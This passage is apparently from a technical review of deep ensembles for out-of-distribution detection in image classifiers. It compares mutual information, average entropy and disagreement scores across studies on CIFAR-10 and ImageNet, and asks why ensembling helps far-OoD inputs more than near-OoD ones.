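On ImageNet, a single DenseNet using the energy score had a mean AUROC of 86.6%, almost the same as the 86.7% of a ResNet-50 with three times as many parameters. Combining three DenseNets raised the mean to 88.7%, so ensembling helped more than switching to the larger network. However, the two networks differed in design as well as size, and a larger DenseNet might have done better than the ResNet-50.

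Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, avoided this problem by varying size within one family of networks. They trained five sizes each of EfficientNet and MobileNet-V2 on ImageNet-1K, formed two-member ensembles at every size, and counted the arithmetic operations needed per image. With an ensemble, the detector reliably accepted a smaller share of the OoD inputs from iNaturalist and OpenImage-O than with a single member, but it needed twice the computation. Scaling up a single network helped less consistently, and larger EfficientNets did not always do better on iNaturalist.

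To compare computation more fairly, Xia and Bouganis ran the second member only on inputs whose first score was close to the detection threshold. These cascades matched or outperformed single networks at equal average computation in every detection test, but only after an adjustment. With the original settings, too many OoD inputs scored near the threshold and needed the second network, so some cascades did worse than single networks. The adjustment requires a sample of unlabelled inputs from actual use, and in these tests half of the inputs were OoD. Cascades save computation only at prediction time, since both members still need training.

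Evidence is mixed on whether detection simply follows accuracy, as the argument for a larger network assumes. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019) found that it largely did across single networks of different depths and widths. Networks of different depth but similar accuracy detected OoD inputs about equally well. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compared ordinary ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian neural networks and found that, with 10 or 20 members, the Bayesian ensembles generally had a higher AUROC for OoD detection but predicted ID data less well.

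A single network can also match an ensemble without being enlarged in the way Abe and colleagues propose. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) introduces MoDEX, a specially trained network that combines several internal predictions in one pass. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.5%, about the same as that of a five-member ensemble. Its detection score was 91.6 on the house numbers of SVHN, against 84.8 for the ensemble, but the two were practically equal on the near-OoD classes of CIFAR-100, at 89.3 and 89.2. The advantage on SVHN may come from the training method instead of the network's capacity.

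## Whether disagreement tells more than the members' own uncertainty

If disagreement marks unfamiliar inputs, an ensemble's members should disagree more about an OoD input than about a familiar input that leaves them equally unsure. Neither error cancelling nor the view that an ensemble works like a larger network requires this. Two studies from 2022 compared such inputs on trained networks and found little difference. A 2026 benchmark seems to conflict with these results, because its ensembles detected OoD inputs quite well using disagreement alone.

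### What the comparison can show

Let $A$ be the members' average entropy on an input and $I$ their mutual information (MI). The best possible detector with access to both values ranks inputs by how much more often those values occur among OoD inputs than among ID inputs. This ratio is a product of two factors:

$$\frac{p(A, I \mid \text{OoD})}{p(A, I \mid \text{ID})} = \underbrace{\frac{p(A \mid \text{OoD})}{p(A \mid \text{ID})}}_{\text{members' own uncertainty}} \times \underbrace{\frac{p(I \mid A, \text{OoD})}{p(I \mid A, \text{ID})}}_{\text{added by disagreement}}$$

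If ID and OoD inputs with the same average entropy have the same distribution of MI, the factor for disagreement is 1 for every input, and MI gives the detector no information beyond average entropy.

MI can still be much higher on OoD inputs overall. Suppose MI is 0.05 on every easy input and 0.30 on every hard input, whether ID or OoD, and that 20% of ID inputs and 70% of OoD inputs are hard. Mean MI is then 0.10 on ID inputs and 0.225 on OoD inputs, and MI has an AUROC of 75% as a detector. But average entropy also separates easy inputs from hard ones, so it has the same AUROC, and adding MI to it does not improve detection.

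### Shifted images from the same classes

Abe and colleagues compared disagreement with the members' own uncertainty in ten five-member ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. They measured disagreement by the variance of the members' probabilities and individual uncertainty by the matching quadratic measure. They estimated the expected variance at each level of average individual uncertainty, separately for in-distribution and shifted images.

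An ensemble of WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 had higher variance on CINIC-10 than on CIFAR-10, and an ensemble of AlexNets had higher variance on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. But when the members were equally uncertain individually, the distributions of variance were very similar across each pair of datasets, and expected variance was nearly the same. Abe and colleagues found the same pattern in their other ensembles and on images with synthetic corruptions such as blur and fog. The remaining differences in expected variance were only a few percentage points, not statistically significant, or both.

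They conclude that variance rises on shifted data because the members are individually unsure about more of the images. The members disagree about these images no more than about familiar ones that leave them equally unsure.

This counts against the disagreement view, whose proponents also use it to explain why ensembles become more uncertain on shifted data. But every shifted image still belongs to one of the training classes. Training on dogs probably constrains predictions for an unusual photograph of a dog more than predictions for an animal the networks have never seen. ImageNetV2 is also a mild shift, since its collectors followed the original ImageNet procedure.

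### Inputs from new classes

Xia and Bouganis made a similar comparison for new classes, using their five ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-200. They plotted the distribution of MI at each level of average entropy for ID images and for several OoD datasets. The distributions were again similar, except that MI was slightly higher on Textures than on ID images with the same average entropy.

The comparison relies on plotted histograms instead of a statistical test, but the detection results offer a rough check. Ensemble entropy is average entropy plus MI, so if disagreement adds useful information, ensemble entropy should detect better than average entropy alone. It did on Textures, but on iNaturalist, adding MI lowered AUROC from 91.7% to 91.1% and raised FPR95 from 52.3% to 57.2%. On OpenImage-O, FPR95 rose from 66.5% to 67.8%.

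The check is rough because ensemble entropy is the equally weighted sum of MI and average entropy, and another weighting might reveal some information that the plain sum obscures. MI also varied much less between inputs than average entropy did, so average entropy largely determined the order of the sums. This explains why the two scores had almost the same mean AUROC.

### MI as a detector on its own

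In the strongest version of the disagreement view, MI alone should detect OoD inputs at least as well as average entropy. In this experiment it did worse than the entropy of a single network:

| OoD inputs | AUROC, single-network entropy | AUROC, average entropy | AUROC, MI | FPR95, single-network entropy | FPR95, average entropy | FPR95, MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ImageNet-200 | 78.18% | 79.75% | 77.94% | 82.33% | 80.40% | 84.18% |
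| Caltech-45 | 86.13% | 88.22% | 83.75% | 63.96% | 59.31% | 79.36% |
| OpenImage-O | 86.21% | 88.29% | 83.46% | 70.76% | 66.50% | 78.40% |
| iNaturalist | 89.64% | 91.67% | 81.97% | 59.22% | 52.31% | 90.05% |
| Mean of nine datasets | 85.98% | 88.07% | 83.46% | 62.12% | 57.48% | 78.84% |

The AUROCs for MI are all far above 50%, so the members disagreed more on OoD inputs than on ID inputs. But on average, the entropy of a single network detected OoD inputs better than the disagreement among all five. Of the four datasets in the table, iNaturalist had the largest gap between the two methods. There, a threshold on MI that accepted 95% of ID inputs also accepted 90% of OoD inputs. Xia and Bouganis note that Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales had already found in 2021 that MI was weak at ImageNet scale.

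### Why unsure members show little disagreement

Xia and Bouganis attribute the poor results to the fact that MI is high only when each member is confident and the members predict different classes. If one member gives the first of two classes a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.05, their average entropy is 0.20 and their MI is 0.49. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40 instead, the members still prefer different classes, but their average entropy is 0.67 and their MI is only 0.02.

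With two classes, MI is low in the second case because average entropy is already close to its maximum, $\log 2 = 0.69$. This limit matters less with 200 classes, where average entropy and MI can add up to as much as 5.3. If two members each spread their probability evenly over ten of those classes, average entropy is 2.3. MI is then 0.69 if the members have no classes in common, 0.14 if they share eight, and zero if they share all ten. For an input from a new class, members with the same design and training data may well split their probability between the same few similar classes, such as several breeds of dog. MI would then be low even though average entropy is well below its maximum.

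MI can therefore be quite low on the OoD inputs that average entropy detects most easily. Xia and Bouganis write that MI fails because average entropy works well. (One sentence in their paper says average entropy is "much lower" on OoD data, but their argument and AUROCs require it to be higher.) Meanwhile, some ID inputs have high MI because the members confidently give them different labels. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs has to accept most of these high-MI inputs too, which could explain why FPR95 worsened more than AUROC.

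### Images selected to make a network confident

ImageNet-O was the exception. Xia and Bouganis report that MI did best on this dataset, whose creators looked for images from outside the ImageNet classes that a trained ResNet was nevertheless confident about. Single-network entropy had an AUROC of only 76.5% on these images, and ensemble entropy reached 79.2%.

They suggest that the selection also made the ensemble's members more confident, so their entropies were less useful for detection and their predictions had more room to differ. They point to a similar effect in machine translation, where a model sometimes copies an unfamiliar sentence with high confidence instead of translating it. Measures of disagreement between models can detect these cases.

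The result is the best evidence in this study for using disagreement, since it concerns inputs on which a single network fails. But it does not show that MI adds information to average entropy. MI is low when all members are confident in the same class and can also be low when they are very unsure, so it is often highest in between. If many ImageNet-O images fall in this middle range, MI can rank them better than average entropy does, even if ID images with the same average entropy have equally high MI. ImageNet-O is also unusual because its images were selected for one network's confident mistakes, which separately trained networks need not all share.

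### A benchmark in which MI beats a single network

Hofman and colleagues reached a different result in the *probly* benchmark. They used the MI of a deep ensemble trained on ImageNet-1K to detect far-OoD inputs, and it reached an AUROC of 82.0%, against 77.9% for a single network. The inputs came from iNaturalist and Textures, which Xia and Bouganis had also used.

The two studies differ in several ways:

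| | Xia and Bouganis | Hofman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training classes | 200 | 1,000 |
| Members | 5 | 10 |
| Member training | 90 epochs from random weights | 20 epochs from shared pretrained weights |
| AUROC of MI on iNaturalist | 82.0% | 81.5% |
| AUROC of a single network, mean of iNaturalist and Textures | 89.2% | 77.9% |

MI performed almost equally well on iNaturalist in both studies. Their results conflict mostly because the single networks used as baselines differ by about 11 percentage points in AUROC, so MI beat the weaker one and lost to the stronger one.

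The number of classes probably explains some of the difference between the baselines, because a classifier with 1,000 classes has more familiar inputs to be unsure about. But Zhang and colleagues reported that the confidence of a single ImageNet-1K network reached an AUROC of 85.2% on far-OoD inputs, with OpenImage-O as a third dataset. The fine-tuning recipe may also have made the *probly* baseline worse, although the benchmark does not test this.

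It is also unclear which score the baseline uses. Hofman and colleagues detect OoD inputs by each method's epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge. For a deep ensemble this is MI, which measures disagreement between members. A single network has no other members to compare with, so its score has to measure something else, probably the entropy or confidence of its prediction. Temperature scaling, which adjusts one number on held-out data, raised the single network's far-OoD AUROC from 77.9% to 80.3%, more than half of the improvement that came from training ten networks.

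Ensemble size is unlikely to explain the conflict. Ten members give a more precise estimate of disagreement than five, but in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, going from five to ten members raised the AUROC of a related score by at most one percentage point. The shared pretrained weights are not an obvious explanation either, because they should make the members more alike and so reduce disagreement.

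The benchmark's CIFAR-10 ensembles, whose members started from random weights, also detected CIFAR-100 images better than a single network did, with an AUROC of 90.1% for their MI against 87.2%. However, ensembles with the same architecture don't always do this well. In an earlier experiment with ResNet-18 networks, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier measured an AUROC of only 86.0% for an ensemble's MI on the same pair of datasets.

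These comparisons don't show whether disagreement adds information, because they compare an ensemble's MI with a single network and not with the average entropy of the ensemble's own members. That average might have improved on the single network just as much, as it did for Xia and Bouganis. The benchmark does show that MI can be a useful detector at ImageNet scale, so the earlier failure was not universal. There is strong evidence, from all of these studies, that disagreement rises on OoD inputs, but only weak evidence that it adds information beyond average entropy. For new classes, the direct comparison covers one ensemble trained on 200 classes.

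### Choosing a measure of disagreement

The results also depend on how one measures disagreement. Using the same trained ensembles, Hofman and colleagues replaced MI with either the variance of the probabilities (which they call the Brier measure) or the disagreement term in the equation for ensemble confidence (the zero-one measure). The table gives AUROCs.

| Training data | OoD inputs | MI | Variance | Disagreement term |
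|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.1% | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.8% | 93.8% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard | 71.7% | 70.5% | 66.3% |
| ImageNet-1K | NINCO | 84.9% | 78.7% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet-1K | Textures | 82.5% | 79.7% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-1K | iNaturalist | 81.5% | 78.5% | 75.3% |

Variance was nearly as good as MI on CIFAR-10 but trailed it on ImageNet, by more than six percentage points on NINCO. The disagreement term was the weakest measure on every dataset. The earlier experiment by Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier ranked the three measures in the same order on CIFAR-100: 86.0% for MI, 85.2% for variance and 76.2% for the disagreement term. They warn that MI's lead may depend on the kind of unfamiliar input and on how one evaluates detection.

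The disagreement term is weak because it is exactly zero whenever all members rank the same class first. According to Hofman and colleagues, this happens for most inputs, both ID and OoD. Suppose the members agree on the top class for 90% of ID inputs and 40% of OoD inputs. Then 36% of ID–OoD pairs are tied at zero, and each tie counts as half correct. Even if the remaining scores are ordered as well as possible, AUROC cannot exceed 78%.

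This also limits how much disagreement can help an ensemble that scores inputs by confidence. Disagreement can improve the ranking of two inputs only if members differ on the top class for at least one of them. Any other improvement must come from averaging the members' own confidences.

### MI also reflects the members' uncertainty

MI detects differences that the disagreement term misses, but it responds to more than disagreement. Suppose there are two classes and the members give the likelier one a probability close to $p$. Let $v$ be the variance of their log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which for two classes is the difference between the logits. If $v$ is small,

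$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,v$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is larger when each member is less certain. With the same variance in the log-odds, MI is about twelve times as high at $p = 0.60$ as at $p = 0.98$. An OoD input that makes every member less confident can therefore have higher MI than a familiar input, even if the members' log-odds differ no more.

SubEnsemble, a method in the same benchmark that needs less compute, may illustrate this. Its ten members share one network and differ only in their final linear layer. For ImageNet-1K, its disagreement term, which reflects differences in the members' top class, was barely better than chance at distinguishing Textures images from ID ones, with an AUROC of 53.7%. Its MI still reached 81.5%, only one percentage point below the full ensemble's. On NINCO, the disagreement term scored 56.9% and MI 80.3%.

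SubEnsemble's MI was much less useful on iNaturalist (65.1%) and SSB-hard (55.9%), and it was close to chance on every OoD dataset for CIFAR-10. Shared uncertainty therefore cannot replace a full ensemble in general. The results on Textures and NINCO do not prove that uncertainty alone raised MI, because the final layers may also have produced more varied logits on those images. Comparing inputs with the same average entropy helps separate these explanations, because the members' own uncertainty stays roughly constant while their logits can still differ.

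## Why the gain can be large for far-OoD inputs and small for near-OoD inputs

Ensembling improves detection more on some unfamiliar inputs than on others. In the ImageNet part of the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues found a gain of 4.1 percentage points of AUROC on far-OoD inputs and only 0.6 points on near-OoD inputs. On CIFAR-10, near-OoD inputs gained more. Part of this contrast comes from the choice of scores and datasets.

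### The pattern and its exceptions

The table shows AUROCs for one network and for ensembles of ten, with the spread over three runs. The "entropy range" is a second way to score the same ten networks. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class, then finds the lowest and highest possible entropy among all predictions within those limits. The score is the difference between these two entropies. Hofman and colleagues list this method as CreWra.

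| Training data | Model and score | Near-OoD | Far-OoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | One network | 77.7% ± 0.2 | 77.9% ± 0.3 |
| ImageNet-1K | One network, temperature-scaled | 78.8% ± 0.1 | 80.3% ± 0.3 |
| ImageNet-1K | Ten networks, MI | 78.3% ± 0.1 | 82.0% ± 0.2 |
| ImageNet-1K | Ten networks, entropy range | 80.0% ± 0.1 | 82.8% ± 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | One network | 87.2% ± 0.1 | 91.2% ± 1.4 |
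| CIFAR-10 | One network, temperature-scaled | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 91.9% ± 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ten networks, MI | 90.1% ± 0.1 | 92.8% ± 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ten networks, entropy range | 91.8% ± 0.1 | 95.2% ± 0.2 |

The 0.6-point gain reflects both averaging and a change of score, because only the ensemble is scored by mutual information (MI). When scored by the entropy range instead, the same ten networks gained 2.3 points on near-OoD inputs and 4.9 on far-OoD inputs. The far-OoD gain is still about twice as large, but using MI, a weak score, had removed much of the near-OoD gain. MI from ten networks even did slightly worse on near-OoD inputs than one temperature-scaled network.

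The near-OoD average also combines two very different datasets. MI had an AUROC of 71.7% on SSB-hard and 84.9% on NINCO, and the NINCO score is higher than its score on either far-OoD dataset. An average gain of 0.6 points could come from a clear gain on NINCO and a loss on SSB-hard.

On CIFAR-10, the pattern was reversed, with MI gaining 2.9 points on near-OoD inputs and 1.6 on far-OoD inputs. The far-OoD gain is uncertain because single networks varied between runs by almost as much. With the entropy range, the gains were 4.6 and 4.0 points, so the reversal nearly disappears.

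*Perturb and Correct* tested a five-member CIFAR-10 ensemble on the full dataset lists of OpenOOD v1.5 and measured 91.1% on near-OoD and 94.6% on far-OoD inputs. Zhang and colleagues reported 88.0% and 90.7% for the confidence of one network on the same lists. That suggests gains of roughly 3 and 4 points, but the two papers trained different networks. The closest single-network comparison within *Perturb and Correct* is ReAct, which caps unusually large activations before computing energy. It scored 88.6% and 92.5%, so the ensemble led by 2.5 and 2.1 points. Near-OoD inputs therefore seem to benefit about as much as far-OoD ones on CIFAR-10, unlike on ImageNet, where the near-OoD gain is very small.

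The most recent comparison that uses the same score for single networks and ensembles is from 2022. The next table gives Xia and Bouganis's confidence results for single ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-200 and for an ensemble of five. The range is two standard deviations either side of the single-network mean.

| OoD inputs | One network | Five networks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ImageNet-200 | 77.6% ± 1.2 | 79.3% | 1.7 |
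| ImageNet-O | 75.5% ± 0.6 | 78.3% | 2.8 |
| Caltech-45 | 84.5% ± 1.2 | 86.7% | 2.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 85.1% ± 1.0 | 87.2% | 2.2 |
| iNaturalist | 88.4% ± 0.9 | 90.0% | 1.6 |
| Textures | 87.0% ± 1.4 | 90.2% | 3.2 |
| Colonoscopy (video frames) | 90.7% ± 1.8 | 92.9% | 2.3 |
| Colorectal (tissue under a microscope) | 89.8% ± 5.2 | 91.0% | 1.2 |
| Noise (random pixels) | 81.7% ± 6.5 | 84.4% | 2.7 |

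The near-OoD set, Near-ImageNet-200, gained 1.7 points, modestly less than the average of 2.3 for the other eight sets. Two of those eight gained less than Near-ImageNet-200 even though they look nothing like near-OoD data. One contains photographs of wild plants and animals, and the other contains images of tissue samples. The contrast looks sharper in FPR95, which fell by 7.0 points on Textures (from 60.5% to 53.5%) but by only 0.9 on Near-ImageNet-200 (from 82.2% to 81.3%). On Noise, FPR95 got slightly worse.

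### How the starting point limits the gain

AUROC cannot exceed 100%, so a detector that is already good has little left to gain. A detector close to chance also has little to gain. The simple model of cancelling errors shows both limits. In this model, averaging shrinks only the part of a score that is specific to one network. Suppose this part accounts for a fifth of the variance and the ensemble has five members.

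| AUROC of one network | AUROC of five networks | Gain in points | Share of wrongly ordered pairs corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53.7% | 54.0% | 0.3 | 1% |
| 75.0% | 76.9% | 1.9 | 8% |
| 90.0% | 91.9% | 1.9 | 19% |
| 98.0% | 98.7% | 0.7 | 37% |

Averaging removes exactly the same amount of noise in every row, but the gain in points rises and then falls as the starting AUROC increases. The share of wrongly ordered pairs that the ensemble corrects also depends on the starting AUROC, and keeps growing with it. The two measures can disagree about which group gained more. With the entropy range on CIFAR-10, the gain in points was larger for near-OoD inputs, but the ensemble corrected 36% of the wrongly ordered near-OoD pairs and 45% of the far-OoD ones.

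The best achievable score on some datasets is below 100%. If a tenth of the images in an OoD set really show a training class, a detector that is perfect on all the other images still scores only about 95%. Such mislabeled images are more likely in near-OoD sets, whose classes are close to the training classes, though NINCO was checked by hand and should be free of them.

The safest comparisons are therefore between datasets on which single networks do equally well. In the ImageNet result of Hofman and colleagues, single networks scored almost the same on both datasets (77.7% and 77.9%), so neither a ceiling nor a floor can explain why the gains were so different. In the 2022 results, single networks also scored similarly on iNaturalist (88.4%) and Textures (87.0%), but the gain on Textures was twice as large. Far-OoD datasets evidently differ among themselves about as much as they differ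 from near-OoD ones.

### New classes that look like a training class

Li and colleagues' airplane-cat-truck classifier gave dogs almost the same features as cats, although it was trained well enough to label 95% of test images from its own three classes correctly. Another score would not have helped much. Confidence, entropy and energy are all calculated from the logits, which the network computes from those same features, so these scores cannot separate inputs whose features are identical.

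Li and colleagues tested how well the features of larger networks distinguish ID from OoD images. They trained a linear classifier on features of both kinds of image, an advantage that OoD detectors don't usually have, and tested it on held-out images of the same two kinds. They did this for two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate ID images from those in ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes that they treat as a hard near-OoD problem. With the features of a far larger transformer, it still ranked more than 5% of the ID–OoD pairs in the wrong order.

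Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses these features, but a detector based on confidence can succeed where a linear classifier fails. Suppose a network has a single feature, with one training class at −3, the other at 3, and all OoD inputs at 0. No linear rule can separate the OoD inputs from both classes, but a confidence threshold separates them perfectly. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, which give a linear classifier many more ways to separate the groups. The result is therefore good evidence that the groups overlap, though it doesn't set a strict limit on detection.

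Far-OoD inputs caused a different kind of error. On iNaturalist and Textures, much of the Mahalanobis detector's error came from features unrelated to the difference between ID and OoD images. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that worked best for a given OoD dataset, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. So the networks' features often separated these inputs from ID images, but the detector used those features poorly. A real detector cannot choose directions this way, because the best directions for one OoD dataset made detection worse on others.

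This may explain why the gains are unequal. If the features contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs but a score reflects it unreliably, the networks may make different mistakes, and averaging can correct some of them. But if no network has learned the difference between dogs and cats, averaging won't help, because they would all classify a dog as a cat with about the confidence they have for real cats.

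Li and colleagues tested single networks, however, so they did not measure whether separately trained networks confuse the same inputs. There are reasons to expect that they do. All members learn the same classes from the same images, so features that are useful to one are useful to the others, unless training deliberately makes the members differ. Li and colleagues also found that a ResNet-50 placed some OoD classes far from its decision boundaries and labelled them with high confidence. Members with slightly different boundaries will disagree about inputs near a boundary, but probably not about inputs deep inside a class's region.

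The evidence from ensembles is indirect. The digit classifiers of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues agreed most on the letter that looks like a 1. In the ImageNet benchmark, the disagreement term did worse on SSB-hard than on iNaturalist or Textures, which fits the explanation because SSB-hard contains the classes most easily confused with the training classes. However, the term did best on NINCO, also a near-OoD set. Feature overlap is established within a single network, but the idea that ensemble members share it is a plausible conjecture with some support.

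The same idea might explain why the near-OoD gain was larger on CIFAR-10. Its near-OoD set, CIFAR-100, includes hamsters and mice, which could be mistaken for cats or dogs in a tiny picture, but also keyboards, cups and skyscrapers. Many of these images are "near" only because they come from the same collection. Averaging has much less to correct on a dataset chosen for confusable classes, such as SSB-hard. Comparing the gain class by class would test this explanation, but nobody seems to have done so.

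Methods other than ensembling also tend to improve near-OoD detection less than far-OoD detection. On ImageNet, temperature scaling raised the AUROC of one network by 1.1 points on near-OoD inputs and 2.4 on far-OoD inputs. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (Zhan, Zhou and Shen, 2026) changed only the training loss. The new loss compares the probability a network gives to an example's class with the probabilities it gives to that class across the whole batch, so raising confidence everywhere does not lower the loss. For ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC of entropy by 6.5 points on the house numbers of SVHN but by only 1.0 on CIFAR-100. Part of the difference between near and far therefore seems to come from the inputs and would appear with almost any method.

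### Familiar images that are hard to label

Detection errors depend on the ID inputs as much as on the OoD ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several training classes but have only one official label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images and compared them with ImageNet-OOD. The networks were much less certain about the multi-class images than about other ID images. When the multi-class images were the only ID inputs, AUROC was only around 60% across several scores.

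Because AUROC is an average over ID inputs, we can calculate how much such images lower it. If they made up 30% of the test set and the detector reached 85% on all other ID images, the overall AUROC would be 77.5%.

Ambiguous ID images can explain why the gain is smaller for near-OoD inputs than for far-OoD inputs only if the members disagree about as much on those images as on near-OoD inputs, and disagree more on far-OoD inputs. The ambiguous images alone are not enough, because both comparisons use the same ID images. The following numbers illustrate this.

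| Input | Members' average confidence | Disagreement term | Ensemble confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous ID | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Near-OoD | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Far-OoD | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Before averaging, the ambiguous image has lower confidence than both OoD inputs, so it is ranked incorrectly against each of them. Averaging corrects its ranking against the far-OoD input. Averaging also lowers the near-OoD input's confidence, but it lowers the ambiguous image's confidence by the same amount, so the ranking of those two stays wrong.

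The part about ambiguous ID images has decent support. In the comparisons by Abe and colleagues and by Xia and Bouganis, ensemble members disagreed about as much on familiar images as on equally uncertain unfamiliar ones. The Textures dataset was a partial exception, and it also showed the largest gain from using the ensemble's confidence. A single dataset is weak evidence, but this is what we would expect if the gain depends on how far disagreement on unfamiliar images exceeds disagreement on hard familiar ones.

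The explanation also fits the difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Single networks mislabelled 19% of the ImageNet-200 test images in Xia and Bouganis's experiment, but only about 4% of the CIFAR-10 test images in *Perturb and Correct*. With so few hard ID images, even moderate disagreement between networks on CIFAR-100 stands out. However, the two datasets differ in many other ways, including image size and number of classes. It is well established that ambiguous ID images harm detection by single networks, but the idea that they cause the small near-OoD gains is still a conjecture, because nobody has removed them and measured the gain again.

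### Why detection varies more between some training runs

An ensemble might have more to average out on far-OoD inputs if networks trained with different seeds vary more in how well they detect them. Zhan and colleagues trained five networks with ordinary cross-entropy and measured a standard deviation in AUROC of 0.47 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.43 on SVHN. All six losses in their comparison showed more variation on SVHN. They explain that some of the cross-entropy networks confidently labelled SVHN's house numbers, which look like none of the training classes, and that detection collapsed in those runs.

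Hofman and colleagues found the same thing on CIFAR-10, where 26 of 27 methods varied more between runs on far-OoD inputs than on near-OoD inputs. On ImageNet, only 9 of 24 did. Their ImageNet networks shared pretrained weights, so they may vary less than the networks in other ensembles would.

How much the images in a dataset resemble each other may matter more than how far they are from the training classes. In the 2022 results, detection varied most on Noise and Colorectal, while iNaturalist, another far-OoD set, varied slightly less than Near-ImageNet-200. Noise and Colorectal each contain thousands of images that look much alike, and house numbers are also fairly uniform. If a network happens to respond to random pixels or stained tissue with high confidence, it will probably do so for most of the dataset, and AUROC drops. Such chance responses would largely cancel out over a varied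 collection such as iNaturalist or OpenImage-O. This is a guess from a handful of datasets, but it explains the results better than distance does.

More variation between seeds does not mean a larger gain, however. To see why, split network $m$'s score for an OoD input $x$ into three parts:

$$u_m(x) = c(x) + b_m + \varepsilon_m(x)$$

Here $c(x)$ is common to all networks, $b_m$ shifts every input in the OoD dataset by the same amount, and $\varepsilon_m(x)$ affects only the input $x$. Over thousands of images, the individual errors $\varepsilon_m(x)$ have almost the same total effect on every network's AUROC, so differences in AUROC between seeds mainly reflect the shift $b_m$. But the gain from averaging comes mainly from the individual errors, because they put particular pairs of inputs in the wrong order.

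Suppose the mean scores of ID and OoD inputs differ by 1.8, and each group's scores follow a normal distribution with variance 1.

- Two networks have no individual errors, but one shifts the OoD scores up by 0.6 and the other shifts them down by 0.6. Their AUROCs are 96% and 80%, or 88% on average. Averaging their scores gives 90%, which is worse than the better network.
- Two networks have no shift, but individual errors make up 40% of the variance. Both have an AUROC of 90%, so the seeds do not appear to vary at all. Averaging their scores gives 92%, which is better than either.

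The gain is slightly larger in the second case, even though AUROC does not vary. In a similar calculation for the cross-entropy networks of Zhan and colleagues, averaging any number of networks would raise AUROC by less than half a point, even if shifts caused all of the networks' variation on SVHN. This is only an estimate, because Zhan and colleagues did not test ensembles.

The measured gains do not follow seed variation either. Across the nine datasets of Xia and Bouganis, the correlation between the spread of single-network AUROCs and the gain from ensembling is about −0.1. Colorectal had the second-largest spread and the smallest gain. In the benchmark of Hofman and colleagues, the spread on CIFAR-10 was 1.4 points for far-OoD inputs and 0.1 for near-OoD inputs, yet MI gained more on near-OoD inputs. On ImageNet the spreads were almost equal, but the gains differed widely. In the DenseNets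 of Fang and colleagues, seed variation and gain were linked across detectors rather than across kinds of input, and the link did not hold for transformers.

Seed variation is thus greater on uniform far-OoD datasets, at least for CIFAR-10, but there is little reason to think that it causes the larger gains. Averaging clearly makes detection more dependable. For CIFAR-10, the spread on far-OoD inputs fell from 1.4 points for single networks to 0.3 for the MI of ten-member ensembles, close to the 0.4 expected if the networks varied independently. A single network trained from an unlucky seed may be confident about house numbers, and an ensemble somewhat reduces that risk even where its average gain is small.

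### Far-OoD inputs that fool the network too

A far-OoD input can also share a feature with a training class. The Textures dataset contains 47 categories of surface patterns, including "striped". Li and colleagues found that every score they tried was close to chance at separating striped images from ID images, because the networks were about as confident on both. One likely reason is that ImageNet includes zebras and tigers, and a network that recognises these animals partly by their stripes may also be confident on an image that contains only stripes.

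The dataset average barely shows this failure. Each category has 120 of the 5,640 images, so if a detector scored 87% on the other 46 categories and 50% on striped images, its overall AUROC would fall by less than one point. The average gain on Textures can therefore be large even if there is no gain on the striped images.

An ensemble can help with such images when its members associate the same cue with different classes. If one member predicts "zebra" from stripes, another "tiger" and a third "cloth", averaging lowers the confidence and the detector may flag the image. But if they all predict "zebra", the ensemble is as confident as its members. Backgrounds could cause the same problem. Leaves, grass or water appear behind many ImageNet animals, and members that have all learned to associate these backgrounds with the same classes might agree about an iNaturalist photograph. This would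 fit the small gain on iNaturalist and the failure of MI there in the 2022 experiment.

These are conjectures, because Li and colleagues tested the striped images only on single networks, and the iNaturalist results do not show what the members responded to. One could measure the agreement by recording the class each member chooses for every image. Most members should choose the same wrong class if they respond to a shared cue, whereas separate mistakes should spread over many classes. To learn whether the background is the cue, one would then have to cover or replace it and see whether the members still agree.

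## Whether making members more or less alike changes detection

Comparing an ensemble with a single network cannot separate the effect of disagreement from the other effects of averaging. A more direct test is to change how much the members differ and measure detection again. Researchers have made members more alike by sharing weights between them, and less alike by training them to differ. If disagreement explains the ensemble's advantage, sharing weights should worsen detection and training members to differ should improve it. But the added disagreement helps only if it is greater on OoD inputs than on ID inputs.

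### Members that share most of their weights

The *probly* benchmark of Hofman and colleagues includes two ensembles whose members are far from independent. SubEnsemble varies only the final layer. The members of BatchEnsemble share a weight matrix $W$ in each layer, and member $m$ multiplies it, entry by entry, by a matrix built from two short vectors of its own:

$$W_m = W \circ (r_m s_m^\top)$$

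In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an additional member therefore needs only 2,000 new numbers instead of a million. The table gives AUROCs for ImageNet-1K.

| Model | Near-OoD | Far-OoD |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| SubEnsemble | 68.1% | 73.3% |
| BatchEnsemble | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| Ten separate networks | 78.3% | 82.0% |

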